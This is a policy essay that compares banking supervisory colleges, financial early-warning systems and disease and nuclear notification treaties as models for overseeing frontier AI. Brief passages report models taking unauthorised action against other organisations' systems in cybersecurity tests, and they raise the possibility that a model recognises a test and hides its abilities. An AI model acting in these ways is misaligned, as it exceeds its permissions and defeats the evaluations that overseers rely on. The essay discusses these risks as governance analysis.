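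The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) required a bank to have a capable home supervisor before expanding abroad. The home supervisor should receive financial information on the bank's worldwide operations and check, by inspection or other means, that it is reliable. It should be able to prevent corporate structures that hinder supervision and to stop the bank from opening in particular countries. The home and host supervisors must both consent to a new foreign office, and they should agree that each may gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory.

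If a home supervisor falls short and isn't working to improve, the host should keep the bank out, or it may let the bank in under restrictions if it takes on full supervision of the local business itself. This rule gave hosts some leverage over both the bank and its home government.

The committee set no minimum standard for how much supervisors should tell one another. It concluded that this would still depend largely on the case. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the new rules did not significantly improve international regulation, would be hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use to avoid supervision.

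### How a college works now

Supervisory colleges have since become a normal part of bank supervision. According to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), the home supervisor chooses the members, runs the meetings and keeps the contact list up to date. It can form a "core" college of the supervisors who matter most to the bank and a "universal" college for a wider group, which usually receives less detail. The committee acknowledges a trade-off, since members of a large college tend to share less.

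A host supervisor can easily be left out even when the bank is important to its country. A branch that brings in 1 per cent of a bank's profits may hold a third of the deposits in a small country. The guidance therefore encourages the home supervisor to consider the bank's importance to the host as well as the host's importance to the bank, and a host that is left out can ask why.

Members normally sign confidentiality agreements, often as memoranda between two supervisors. Before signing one, a supervisor should consider whether the other country's law protects information as well as its own does, and whether the other authority can be trusted in practice.

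The Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) gives more direct guidance on warnings than the IOSCO memoranda do. Under this guidance, a home supervisor that suspects a problem with the integrity or management of a bank's foreign office must tell the host supervisor immediately. If it learns of other problems there, it should consult the host, which should report back on what it finds. When a home supervisor inspects an office abroad, the host can require it to use what it learns only for specified supervisory purposes and, as far as the law allows, to get consent before passing it on. These limits can't be absolute, because an inspector who discovers a serious crime may have a legal duty to tell the police at home.

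### What happened at Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank with nearly 3,000 companies in about 50 countries, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Its main London company entered insolvency proceedings the same day. British supervisors could inspect the London company's books, but its survival depended on cash and decisions from New York.

Even within the US, authorities had not shared information freely. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had both been monitoring the bank. They had not shared with each other all the important information they had collected about its liquidity, meaning its cash and the assets it could quickly sell. The SEC and the Federal Reserve had signed an information-sharing agreement in July 2008,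 so permission was evidently not enough to make officials pass on what they knew.

When a bank is close to failure, its home supervisor has an additional reason to withhold information from supervisors in other countries. A host supervisor that learns how bad things are may freeze the bank's local assets to protect its own depositors, which is sensible for the host but can deprive the rest of the group of the cash it needs to survive. The home supervisor may therefore delay the warning until it is too late to be of much use. Better secrecy rules won't solve this problem, because the home supervisor fears what the host will lawfully do with the information.

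After the crisis, the G20 governments backed wider use of colleges, and the Basel Committee published its first principles for them, *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges* (2010). Authorities also set up crisis management groups for the largest banks, where supervisors and the other authorities that would handle a failure can plan for it while the bank is still healthy. Agreeing in advance who will do what gives a host less reason to grab assets when it hears bad news.

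Progress on information sharing was slower. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) cites a review from two years earlier that still listed information sharing among three main challenges. The committee found that practice had improved since then, though it was judging its own members. Its current guidance acknowledges that a home supervisor may still face legal obstacles to sharing information in a crisis, when host supervisors need it most.

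### Looking for a lead supervisor in AI

A college looks well suited to frontier AI, because a handful of developers supply models to much of the world. But BCCI's college of supervisors failed because no authority had power over the whole firm. By the 1992 standards, the lead supervisor for an AI developer would need reliable information about all the developer's important models, including those used only internally. The supervisor would also have to be able to check that information through inspections or its own tests, and have the power to stop a dangerous release at home or abroad.

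For American developers, the natural home supervisor is a US federal agency, but the necessary powers and knowledge are split among several agencies. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the department can cut off foreign access to a model, much as a bank's home supervisor can block expansion abroad. But export control law does not make it a safety supervisor. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but was set up to do so under voluntary agreements. If Axios's account is right, the NSA may know more about unreleased models than the department or the center, but an intelligence agency would be an odd choice to chair a group meant to share information.

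The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. It could act as home supervisor for Mistral, a French developer, but is a host supervisor for American developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise but can't compel developers to cooperate.

Chinese developers have a clearer lead authority in the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires many generative AI services to register before they open to the public. A college it led would have trouble meeting the Basel Committee's test of trust, since Western authorities would doubt that their secrets were safe with it. Chinese officials would probably have the same doubts about an American-led college.

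If no home supervisor is good enough, hosts could try the 1992 remedy and refuse entry. A host can withhold the local licence that a bank usually needs to take deposits, but an AI developer can serve customers over the internet without opening an office. If the developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, people can download their own copies and nobody can recall them. The EU's market is large enough for a threat of exclusion to matter to most developers. But if a small country's hospitals all depend on one model, banning it would hurt the country far more than the developer.

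Each college also follows only one firm, so colleges could miss a weakness common to several developers' models. Finance has separate bodies that look for risks building up across many firms.

Congress could create a lead supervisor for American developers by giving one agency the right to inspect them and share its findings with foreign authorities. Until then, the most plausible substitute is a college of host authorities chaired by the European Commission. Its members could pool what they learn about models already on the market, as far as the confidentiality rules in their AI laws allow. The college would be much less effective for unreleased models. When Anthropic announced Mythos, for example, it would still have had to ask the company for access.

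## Warnings about risks that are still building up

Some risks build up in hundreds of banks at once. In a housing boom, each new loan may look reasonable, but the losses come later, when prices fall and many borrowers stop paying at the same time. To prevent those losses, a regulator has to give the warning during the boom, before there is any incident to report. Such warnings are often wrong because they are forecasts.

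### The Early Warning Exercise

In 2008 the G20 governments asked the IMF and the FSB to look jointly for dangers that could set off further crises. The two bodies do this twice a year, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023). They study tail risks, unlikely events that would do great damage. The IMF usually leads on government debt and the wider economy over the medium to long term, while the FSB concentrates on nearer-term problems in financial regulation and supervision.

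Staff draw on the IMF's regular monitoring of its member countries and on talks with investors and academics. After the IMF's Executive Board and the FSB discuss the findings, senior officials hear them at the spring and annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. The main audience is the International Monetary and Financial Committee, whose members are mostly finance ministers and central bank governors.

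The exercise is meant to help prevent crises and limit the damage (IMF 2010), not to predict when they will happen. For example, a finding might be that a sharp fall in one country's house prices would leave banks in five others short of cash. The finding would include steps the six governments could take in advance.

Officials heard the results of an early round behind closed doors in Istanbul, according to GlobalCapital's *Early warnings will focus politicians' minds, officials hope*. A public warning could start a run on a country's banks, and ministers may discuss their countries' weaknesses more openly in private. But voters and investors can't press a government to act on a warning they never heard. The IMF partly makes up for this by raising the relevant findings in its regular consultations with each country, as its *Forewarned is forearmed* (2010) describes.

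Outsiders have little evidence for judging the exercise because its findings are secret, so they cannot count how many of the warnings came true. Momani, Brooks and colleagues (2013) argued in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* that a series of problems had kept it from reaching its potential, and that the IMF and the FSB had not made the most of working together. Much better evidence exists on how the IMF warned its members before the exercise began.

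### Why the IMF gave so little warning before 2008

*IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a review by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the IMF gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. The IMF's main message was still optimistic in April 2007. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made a crisis possible and told its members about them. They did not expect it to have predicted the date or size of the crisis.

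A warning can fail because nobody sees the danger, because the people who see it don't say so clearly, or because the recipients ignore the warning. The IMF's record includes examples of each.

The IMF largely failed to see the trouble in American mortgages. In April 2006, shortly before US house prices peaked, it argued in its main reports that few borrowers had defaulted in the past, so a slowing housing market would probably do limited damage to the financial system. Its first analysis of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records, came in July 2007, more than six months after the problems surfaced. IMF staff relied heavily on American and British officials, who had data on individual banks that the IMF lacked and were confident that the banks were sound. The US also turned down repeated requests for a full IMF assessment of its financial system. The IMF's Independent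 Evaluation Office (IEO) regretted this, but noted that similar assessments of other rich countries had been too reassuring.

Some people at the IMF saw much of what was coming. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, told a conference of central bankers that a loss of confidence could stop banks lending to one another and cause a severe shortage of cash. The IMF put his speech on its website but did not change its work programme or its main reports. The reports mentioned many of the relevant risks, but only in general terms, without estimating their size, and alongside optimistic forecasts. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink and weak incentives to raise contrary views, among other causes.

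The IMF also had a tool that worked fairly well, but didn't use it on rich countries. From 2001 it ran an internal exercise to find emerging economies at risk of a crisis. With data from September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to tell rich countries' governments that they were included. In 2009 staff applied a new version to data from 2006, and it flagged the US, Britain and Iceland as high risk. But they had designed that version with hindsight, which makes its success less impressive.

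IMF staff gave much the same message at confidential Board sessions as they did in public, and in July 2007 they still expected global growth to remain strong. This is a problem for the Early Warning Exercise because it suggests that confidentiality is not enough to make officials candid.

Even clear warnings sometimes had little effect. IMF staff repeatedly told Latvia that its economy was overheating and its banks were vulnerable. Then a disagreement over the exchange rate damaged relations, and the IMF lost influence with the Latvian authorities just before the crisis. In April 2008, when the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach a trillion dollars, senior officials in some rich countries called the figure alarmist.

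Better data would have helped the IMF see the mortgage problem, but it would not have put Rajan's speech into the IMF's main reports or made Latvia heed the IMF's warnings.

### The EU's "act or explain" rule

A government will find a warning harder to ignore if it has to reply. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which looks for dangers across the EU's financial system, can issue warnings and recommend remedies. According to the ESRB's *Recommendations*, it may address a recommendation to the EU as a whole, a member state, a national authority or an EU body. It decides case by case whether to publish each one, considering that publicity can encourage compliance.

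The recommendations are not legally binding. But under Article 17 of the regulation that governs the ESRB, the recipient must either act or explain why it hasn't, and must report its response to the ESRB and the main EU institutions.

Germany's housing market shows how this works. In June 2019 the ESRB warned Germany about weaknesses that could cause trouble in the medium term, and published the warning that September. House prices kept rising, by more than 10% in 2021 alone. In January 2022 BaFin, the German financial supervisor, announced that banks would have to hold more capital, including a special buffer for home loans. A month later the ESRB published a formal recommendation that Germany do more.

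Higher interest rates began to push German house prices down in the middle of that year, but the banks avoided a mortgage crisis. In July 2024, five years after the original warning, the ESRB published its first assessment of whether Germany had followed the recommendation.

The ESRB was right that house prices could fall, and BaFin acted before they did. But it is hard to say how much credit the ESRB deserves, because BaFin had its own reasons to worry and the banks might have coped without the extra capital. Other countries also acted after warnings in 2019. The Czech Republic, for example, adopted a legal framework for limits on mortgage borrowing (ESRB 2022). In Germany, two and a half years passed between the warning and the new capital requirement. That was quick enough for a housing boom, but an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

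### Missed crises and false alarms

Forecasters can rely less on personal judgement by using statistical indicators. Canetti (2013), a set of slides on the IMF's approach to systemic risk, lists rapid credit growth, high leverage (investment with borrowed money), rising asset prices and changes in lending standards. One of the best known indicators, the credit-to-GDP gap, measures how far the debt of households and firms, as a share of the country's annual output, is from its long-run trend.

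Suppose a country's households and businesses owe 150 per cent of annual output and the trend is 144 per cent, a gap of 6 percentage points. The Basel Committee's guide for bank supervisors suggests extra capital once the gap passes 2 points, rising steadily to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. A gap of 6 is halfway between those points, so the extra capital would be 1.25 per cent. Supervisors can depart from the guide, and sometimes should. A long boom gradually raises the trend, which makes the gap look smaller. The gap also doesn't reflect dangers unrelated to borrowing, such as a cyberattack.

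Any indicator also needs a threshold for raising a flag. A lower threshold catches more crises but gives more false alarms. Suppose an analyst tests an indicator on 1,000 country-years (20 countries over 50 years, for example), and a crisis began in 40 of them. The indicator flags 30 of those 40 (75 per cent), but it also wrongly flags 192 of the 960 calm years (20 per cent). Only 30 of its 222 flags, or about 13.5 per cent, are right.

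The indicator's flags are usually false alarms, even though it sounds accurate, because calm years are much more common than crises. But the flags are still informative. Only 10 of the 778 unflagged years (1.3 per cent) had a crisis, so a crisis is about ten times as likely in a flagged year as in an unflagged one.

A stricter threshold might catch half the crises and flag 5 per cent of calm years:

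| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 30 | 20 |
| Crises missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 192 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13.5% | 29.4% |

The looser threshold catches 10 more crises but raises 154 more flags in total. For a government that responds to every flag, the looser threshold is worthwhile only if catching a crisis saves more than about 15 times the cost of one response. A banking crisis can cost a country a large share of a year's output, so asking banks for more data easily passes that test, but freezing new mortgages may not.

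At the Istanbul meetings, Jean-Pierre Landau, then deputy governor of the French central bank, called for political leaders to make an explicit "social choice" between acting too early, which could slow growth, and letting a bubble grow too large, according to GlobalCapital. Statisticians can work out how many false alarms each warning threshold would produce, but not how many a country should accept.

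Preventing crises can also make an indicator's record look worse. If governments respond to all 222 flags and prevent half of the 30 crises, the record will show 15 correct warnings and 207 apparent false alarms. Officials who judge the indicator by that record may stop using it.

### What financial authorities say about AI

Some of the recent warnings about AI concern an ordinary investment boom. FSB members met in Basel on 16 and 17 November 2026 and discussed the rapid growth of debt that funds AI investment. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report, says borrowers may struggle to repay if AI companies' earnings or valuations disappoint. The same week, Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported similar concerns at the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve. The Bank of England's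 November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and the Bank expects trouble in one market to spread more easily to others. Existing indicators of debt, leverage and share prices are well suited to monitoring this danger.

The technology itself is harder to monitor. In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members about how they did it, and received 28 responses. Its report on the results, the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that most authorities collected data on how many firms used AI, but that few had good measures of the dangers. It suggested a range of indicators, including these:

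| Danger | Suggested indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms depend on a few AI suppliers | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones | Authorities struggle to tell which services are critical |
| Similar models make markets move together | Number of firms using each popular model | No direct measure exists, so this is only a proxy |
| AI helps attackers | Number of AI-related cyberattacks on financial firms | General incident data often don't separate out AI |
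| Firms can't check their own models | Extent of automated decision-making | The output of language models is hard to assess |
| AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions | No specific indicator yet | Methods for finding such systems are immature |

In a working paper that the FSB cites, Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied the second danger by examining share trading during ChatGPT outages. They found that outages were associated with changes in trading volume and in how much prices varied. This suggests that enough investors were using the same chatbot to affect the market, though it doesn't show that they were all buying or selling the same shares.

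Authorities also collect their data too rarely. Fewer than half of those in the survey collected it every year, and none did so more often. An authority that ran its annual survey in March 2026 would not have asked firms about Mythos, which was announced in April, until the following spring.

In 2025 the Bank of England planned to track AI through surveys, a consortium with industry and information from supervisors, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial stability in focus* (2025). A parliamentary committee later accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was using scenarios and simulations to test the risks, as Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported. It was also working with foreign counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading. Scenarios are helpful because they don't require data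 from past AI crises. But someone has to imagine the danger first, and the IMF's stress tests before 2008 missed the risks in new financial products.

By August 2026 the FSB's most immediate concern was the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, sent a letter asking the G20 governments to support the safe release and use of AI models as a priority (FSB, 2026). Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that he also told them many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Bailey wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The letter came after cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute in which models had taken unauthorised action against other organisations' systems.

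In November, the Bank of England likewise pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. These warnings about the behaviour of AI models come from authorities that supervise banks. The FSB can urge governments to make model releases safer, but neither it nor its members can usually inspect a model before release.

### An indicator of frontier AI danger

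The credit-to-GDP gap is useful because many countries can calculate it every quarter in roughly the same way, and economists can compare it with decades of past crises. Frontier AI has no history of catastrophes, so nobody can work out what share of them an indicator would have caught.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is the easiest indicator to measure. The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold for it. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of calculation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. Incident counts will rise as more people use AI and as reporting improves, even if each model becomes safer. An authority could divide the count by the amount of use, but it would need usage data from the developers.

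A closer equivalent to the credit gap would compare the growth of a danger with the growth of society's defences. In cybersecurity, for example, an authority could estimate how long attackers need to exploit a newly discovered flaw and how long organisations take to repair it. If attackers need 5 days and hospitals take 30, hospitals are exposed for 25 days. If new models cut the attackers' time to 1 day, the exposure grows to 29 days even though the hospitals are no slower. Martin reports that security agencies already expect AI to make flaws faster and cheaper to exploit, and that Britain's NCSC has warned organisations to keep pace with repairs. National agencies could publish the length of this exposure monthly and compare it across countries. A similar measure would not help with biological weapons, because a single attack could be a catastrophe and there is no steady stream of smaller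 attacks to measure.

The best indicator of such dangers is probably a direct test of what a model can do, such as asking it for help with a dangerous task under controlled conditions. AI authorities have an advantage here over financial ones, which cannot stage a trial banking crisis.

Such tests would still give many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The test would flag 9 dangerous models and about 500 safe ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be right. But testers can give the flagged models a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 8 dangerous models and 25 safe ones will fail both, and nearly a quarter of the remaining flags will be right. An authority could therefore treat one failed test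 as a reason to investigate and two as a reason to warn other countries. However, the tests may not be independent, because a model that recognises a test and hides its abilities could well pass both.

Testers also need access to the model, and the host country may refuse it, as the US refused the IMF's requests before the crisis. In 2010 the IMF made regular assessments compulsory for 25 places with important financial sectors, including the US. It could do so because its members had already agreed by treaty to its monitoring. No international body has similar authority over the countries that host frontier AI developers.

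## A legal duty to notify: disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

Governments have accepted a binding duty to warn other countries about disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations (2005), and about releases of radiation under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986). Each agreement followed a disaster that one government had been slow to disclose. A state that stays silent can break international law, but neither agreement provides for a fine or any other punishment.

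### What the health rules require

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China's health ministry reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about three months later. Travellers soon carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada, and it killed nearly 800 people worldwide. The international rules of the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had not broken them. WHO's members adopted much broader rules in 2005.

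These Regulations took effect in 2007 and now have 197 parties. One reason they have so many is that WHO regulations, unlike treaties, automatically bind every member that doesn't reject them by a deadline.

Each party has a contact point, called the National IHR Focal Point, which must be reachable at all hours. Each government decides how much freedom to give this office. Britain's communications protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005*, requires its contact point to get the health ministry's approval before notifying WHO, even of a confirmed case of smallpox. This step may catch mistakes, but it also lets a ministry worried about trade delay the notification.

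A country must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and any human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which *Global Public Health Security* sets out:

1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

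If at least two answers are "yes", the country must notify WHO. Officials must go through the questions for certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. But the questions work just as well for a disease nobody has identified, or for a chemical leak. The fourth question, oddly, makes the likelihood of a travel ban a reason to report.

A country should be able to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, which makes three days in all. But the 24-hour limit starts only when officials finish their assessment, so officials who don't want to report can delay notification by prolonging the assessment.

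WHO can use news stories, doctors' messages or tips from other countries without waiting for a government to report an event, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever information it has. If the state turns down WHO's help in assessing the event, and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Countries should also report cases that travellers bring in from abroad, so an outbreak can be detected at a foreign airport.

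### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

In early May 2026, people in Mongbwalu, a town in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were dying of an unidentified illness. WHO heard about the deaths on 5 May, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. Four health workers had died within four days. An official working through Annex 2 at that point might have answered as follows:

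| Question | What officials could know in early May | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Several deaths in a few days, some of them health workers | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knew the cause | Yes |
| Risk of spread abroad? | The province borders Uganda | Probably |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Earlier Ebola outbreaks had led to some, but this might not be Ebola | Possibly |

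Two clear answers were enough to require a notification, even before any laboratory had found the virus. According to Congolese reports cited in the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026), the official notification came on 8 May, three days after the first signal. By then, reports of about 50 deaths were circulating on social media.

The diagnosis took longer because the local laboratory's test, which could detect only the Zaire species of Ebola, came back negative. A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, used a broader test, and genetic sequencing identified the rarer Bundibugyo species on 14 May. WHO officials said they had waited for confirmation before the public announcement on 15 May, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026).

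The worst delay came before anyone had detected an outbreak to report. WHO described "a critical four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, and later said the outbreak had probably begun two months before it was discovered, according to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026). Three Red Cross volunteers may have caught the virus while handling bodies on 27 March. By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Faster notification in May would have gained a few days at most, while a suitable test in Mongbwalu in April might have gained weeks.

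Uganda did much better. It detected its outbreak in six days, notified in less than one and completed its early response in two, according to *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*. By 8 July it had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them from abroad. The Congolese diagnosis probably helped, since it came a day before Uganda declared its own outbreak. Even so, the review found gaps in cross-border data sharing.

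### How long countries take to report

A country may report an outbreak late because it could not detect it sooner or because it did not want to disclose it. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes between capacity and willingness in this way. Researchers usually have only dates to work with, so they can't tell which of the two was missing.

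In Africa, the figures suggest that delays come mainly from limited capacity. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, examined 83 outbreaks from 2024. The median time from the first illness to the first patient's arrival at a health facility was four days, and only 40 per cent of outbreaks met the target of under three days. Notification followed within a median of less than a day, but this was notification within the country, not to WHO, and the health ministries supplied the dates themselves. An earlier study, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, found that detection became faster between 2017 and 2019 while notification became slower.

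Another way to measure delay is to compare official reports with unofficial ones. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* matched 322 influenza reports from 2003 to 2009 with posts on ProMED-mail, a service that circulates outbreak news from doctors, the press and others. On average, the posts appeared about four days before WHO's reports, and in one case 54 days before. WHO spent some of this time checking, so governments did not cause the whole gap.

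WHO's requests for verification give the best view of how reluctant governments respond. Between July 2020 and June 2021, WHO asked governments in the Americas about 12 events that it had found through the media. Governments verified eight, with a median delay of 1.5 days and a maximum of 28 (Pan American Health Organization [PAHO], 2021). Requests about the other four were still unanswered months later. Reporting in the region has since improved in one respect, with national authorities the first source for 80 per cent of all events in the period to March 2024 (PAHO, 2024), up from 70 per cent in the earlier period. But WHO told its members in 2024 that it was still seeing delays worldwide.

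Some delays may occur because officials are unsure whether an event qualifies. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, suggested more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who report events. More prescriptive criteria would give a reluctant official less room to argue, but could also exclude a disease that the drafters had not anticipated, as the pre-2005 list excluded SARS.

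### Ebola in 2014 and the first weeks of COVID-19

A warning can also lose its value if the response is slow. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus the following March. Guinea then promptly notified WHO, which did not declare an international emergency until 8 August 2014, more than four months later. The epidemic killed over 11,000 people. A review committee later mostly blamed countries' failure to do what the Regulations required, such as building adequate surveillance, rather than the text itself.

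COVID-19 exposed problems on both sides. In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reconstructed the first weeks of the outbreak. On 30 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked, and ProMED reported them. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from that report and from a bulletin on the Wuhan authority's website.

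WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, about a day later than the Regulations allow, with information on 44 patients. WHO alerted other countries on 5 January. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and on 20 January China confirmed publicly that the virus was spreading between people.

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General declared one on 30 January. The panel thought WHO could have done so about a week earlier. It also found that the Regulations slowed WHO down, and that WHO could have told countries sooner to assume the virus spread between people. But the panel considered February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. The power to use unofficial reports had worked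 well, since WHO was asking questions within two days of the leak, but it did not let WHO make China answer fully or make other governments prepare.

### The penalty for reporting first

South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Scientists there and in Botswana had found it within weeks of its appearance, and WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. By then Britain had announced a ban on flights from six countries in southern Africa. The US and the European Union followed with their own restrictions. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

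The bans probably bought little time. Dutch authorities soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. Britain dropped its restrictions in mid-December because Omicron was already spreading there. The countries that reported first lost tourists in their summer season, while countries where it had circulated unnoticed did not face the same bans.

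Uganda had a similar experience in 2026. After it announced its Ebola outbreak, the US strictly limited travel by US officials to western Uganda and advised them against personal trips there. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked countries with restrictions to reconsider them, because Uganda was reporting openly and the restrictions mainly hurt its economy, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

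Travel restrictions can be rational. A government that knows little about a new virus may reasonably want a few days to prepare, and its voters will blame it for an imported epidemic but not for another country's lost tourism. But if every government imposes restrictions for these reasons, the next country to find a variant will have an incentive to delay reporting it.

The Regulations try to reduce this penalty in two ways. First, WHO generally doesn't share a country's notification with other governments until it has declared an emergency, has confirmed international spread, or has evidence that the outbreak needs wider action. This lets officials consult WHO early without setting off a panic. Confidentiality does little for a country whose outbreak is already in the news, or whose own scientists publish their findings, as South Africa's did.

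Second, countries may not restrict travel more than they need to achieve the health protection they want. A country that refuses entry to travellers must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider, but can't overrule it. Dozens of countries restricted travel more than WHO advised in 2014, and many more did in 2020. In November 2026, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) still advised against any restriction on travel to or trade with the affected countries.

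Another possible remedy is to pay the country that reports. In 2017 the World Bank launched a scheme, partly a form of insurance, to send poor countries money during epidemics. For Ebola, the insurance required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A payment with that condition can't reward a country for preventing deaths abroad. An Ebola outbreak in Congo from 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,200 people, almost all of them in Congo, so the insurance paid nothing. It did pay about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after the disease had spread around the world, and the Bank closed the scheme in 2021.

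WHO's members are now negotiating a different kind of reward. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in 2025, countries that share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens would have a claim to some of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Members have had trouble with the details, and in May 2026 they postponed the annex on this exchange to a special session later in the year or to May 2027. The agreement can't open for signature without the annex (WHO, 2026). Nobody yet knows whether such a reward would lead countries to report outbreaks earlier.

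### What changed in 2025

The US began a reform of the Regulations in 2022 by proposing a broad package of changes. WHO's members adopted a smaller set of amendments in June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also set up a committee of member states to discuss how well the rules are working. The committee can advise and encourage governments, but it is not a compliance body.

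The members rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency but still need a response, so WHO still has no formal alert level below an emergency. Yet an early warning is most useful before an event becomes an emergency. When countries dispute travel restrictions, the amendments only let the Director-General help them talk to each other.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the US. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval and intended to accept the amendments once they had it. The other four (Argentina, Israel, Italy and the US) seem to have had political reasons, mainly concerns about sovereignty. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier procedural change, so the amendments took effect for them a year later than for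 most states. States that rejected the amendments were still bound by the older text, which already contained the duty to notify and the 24-hour limit.

### From Chernobyl to the nuclear convention

A reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day without telling other countries about the accident. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes ruled out their own plant as the source, worked out from the wind that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet news announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

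The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, but they were voluntary. States adopted a binding convention five months after Chernobyl. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), applies when three conditions hold:

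- the accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel;
- it releases radioactive material or is likely to;
- the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The state must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". The first message covers what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send the information that others need to protect themselves, including the cause, the type and quantity of material, the weather, radiation measurements, protective measures and the expected course of the release. It only has to send what it knows at the time, and must add to it later, so it can't use missing data as an excuse to wait. The IAEA passes the notification on to its members and the other parties. Each state keeps a contact point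 available around the clock.

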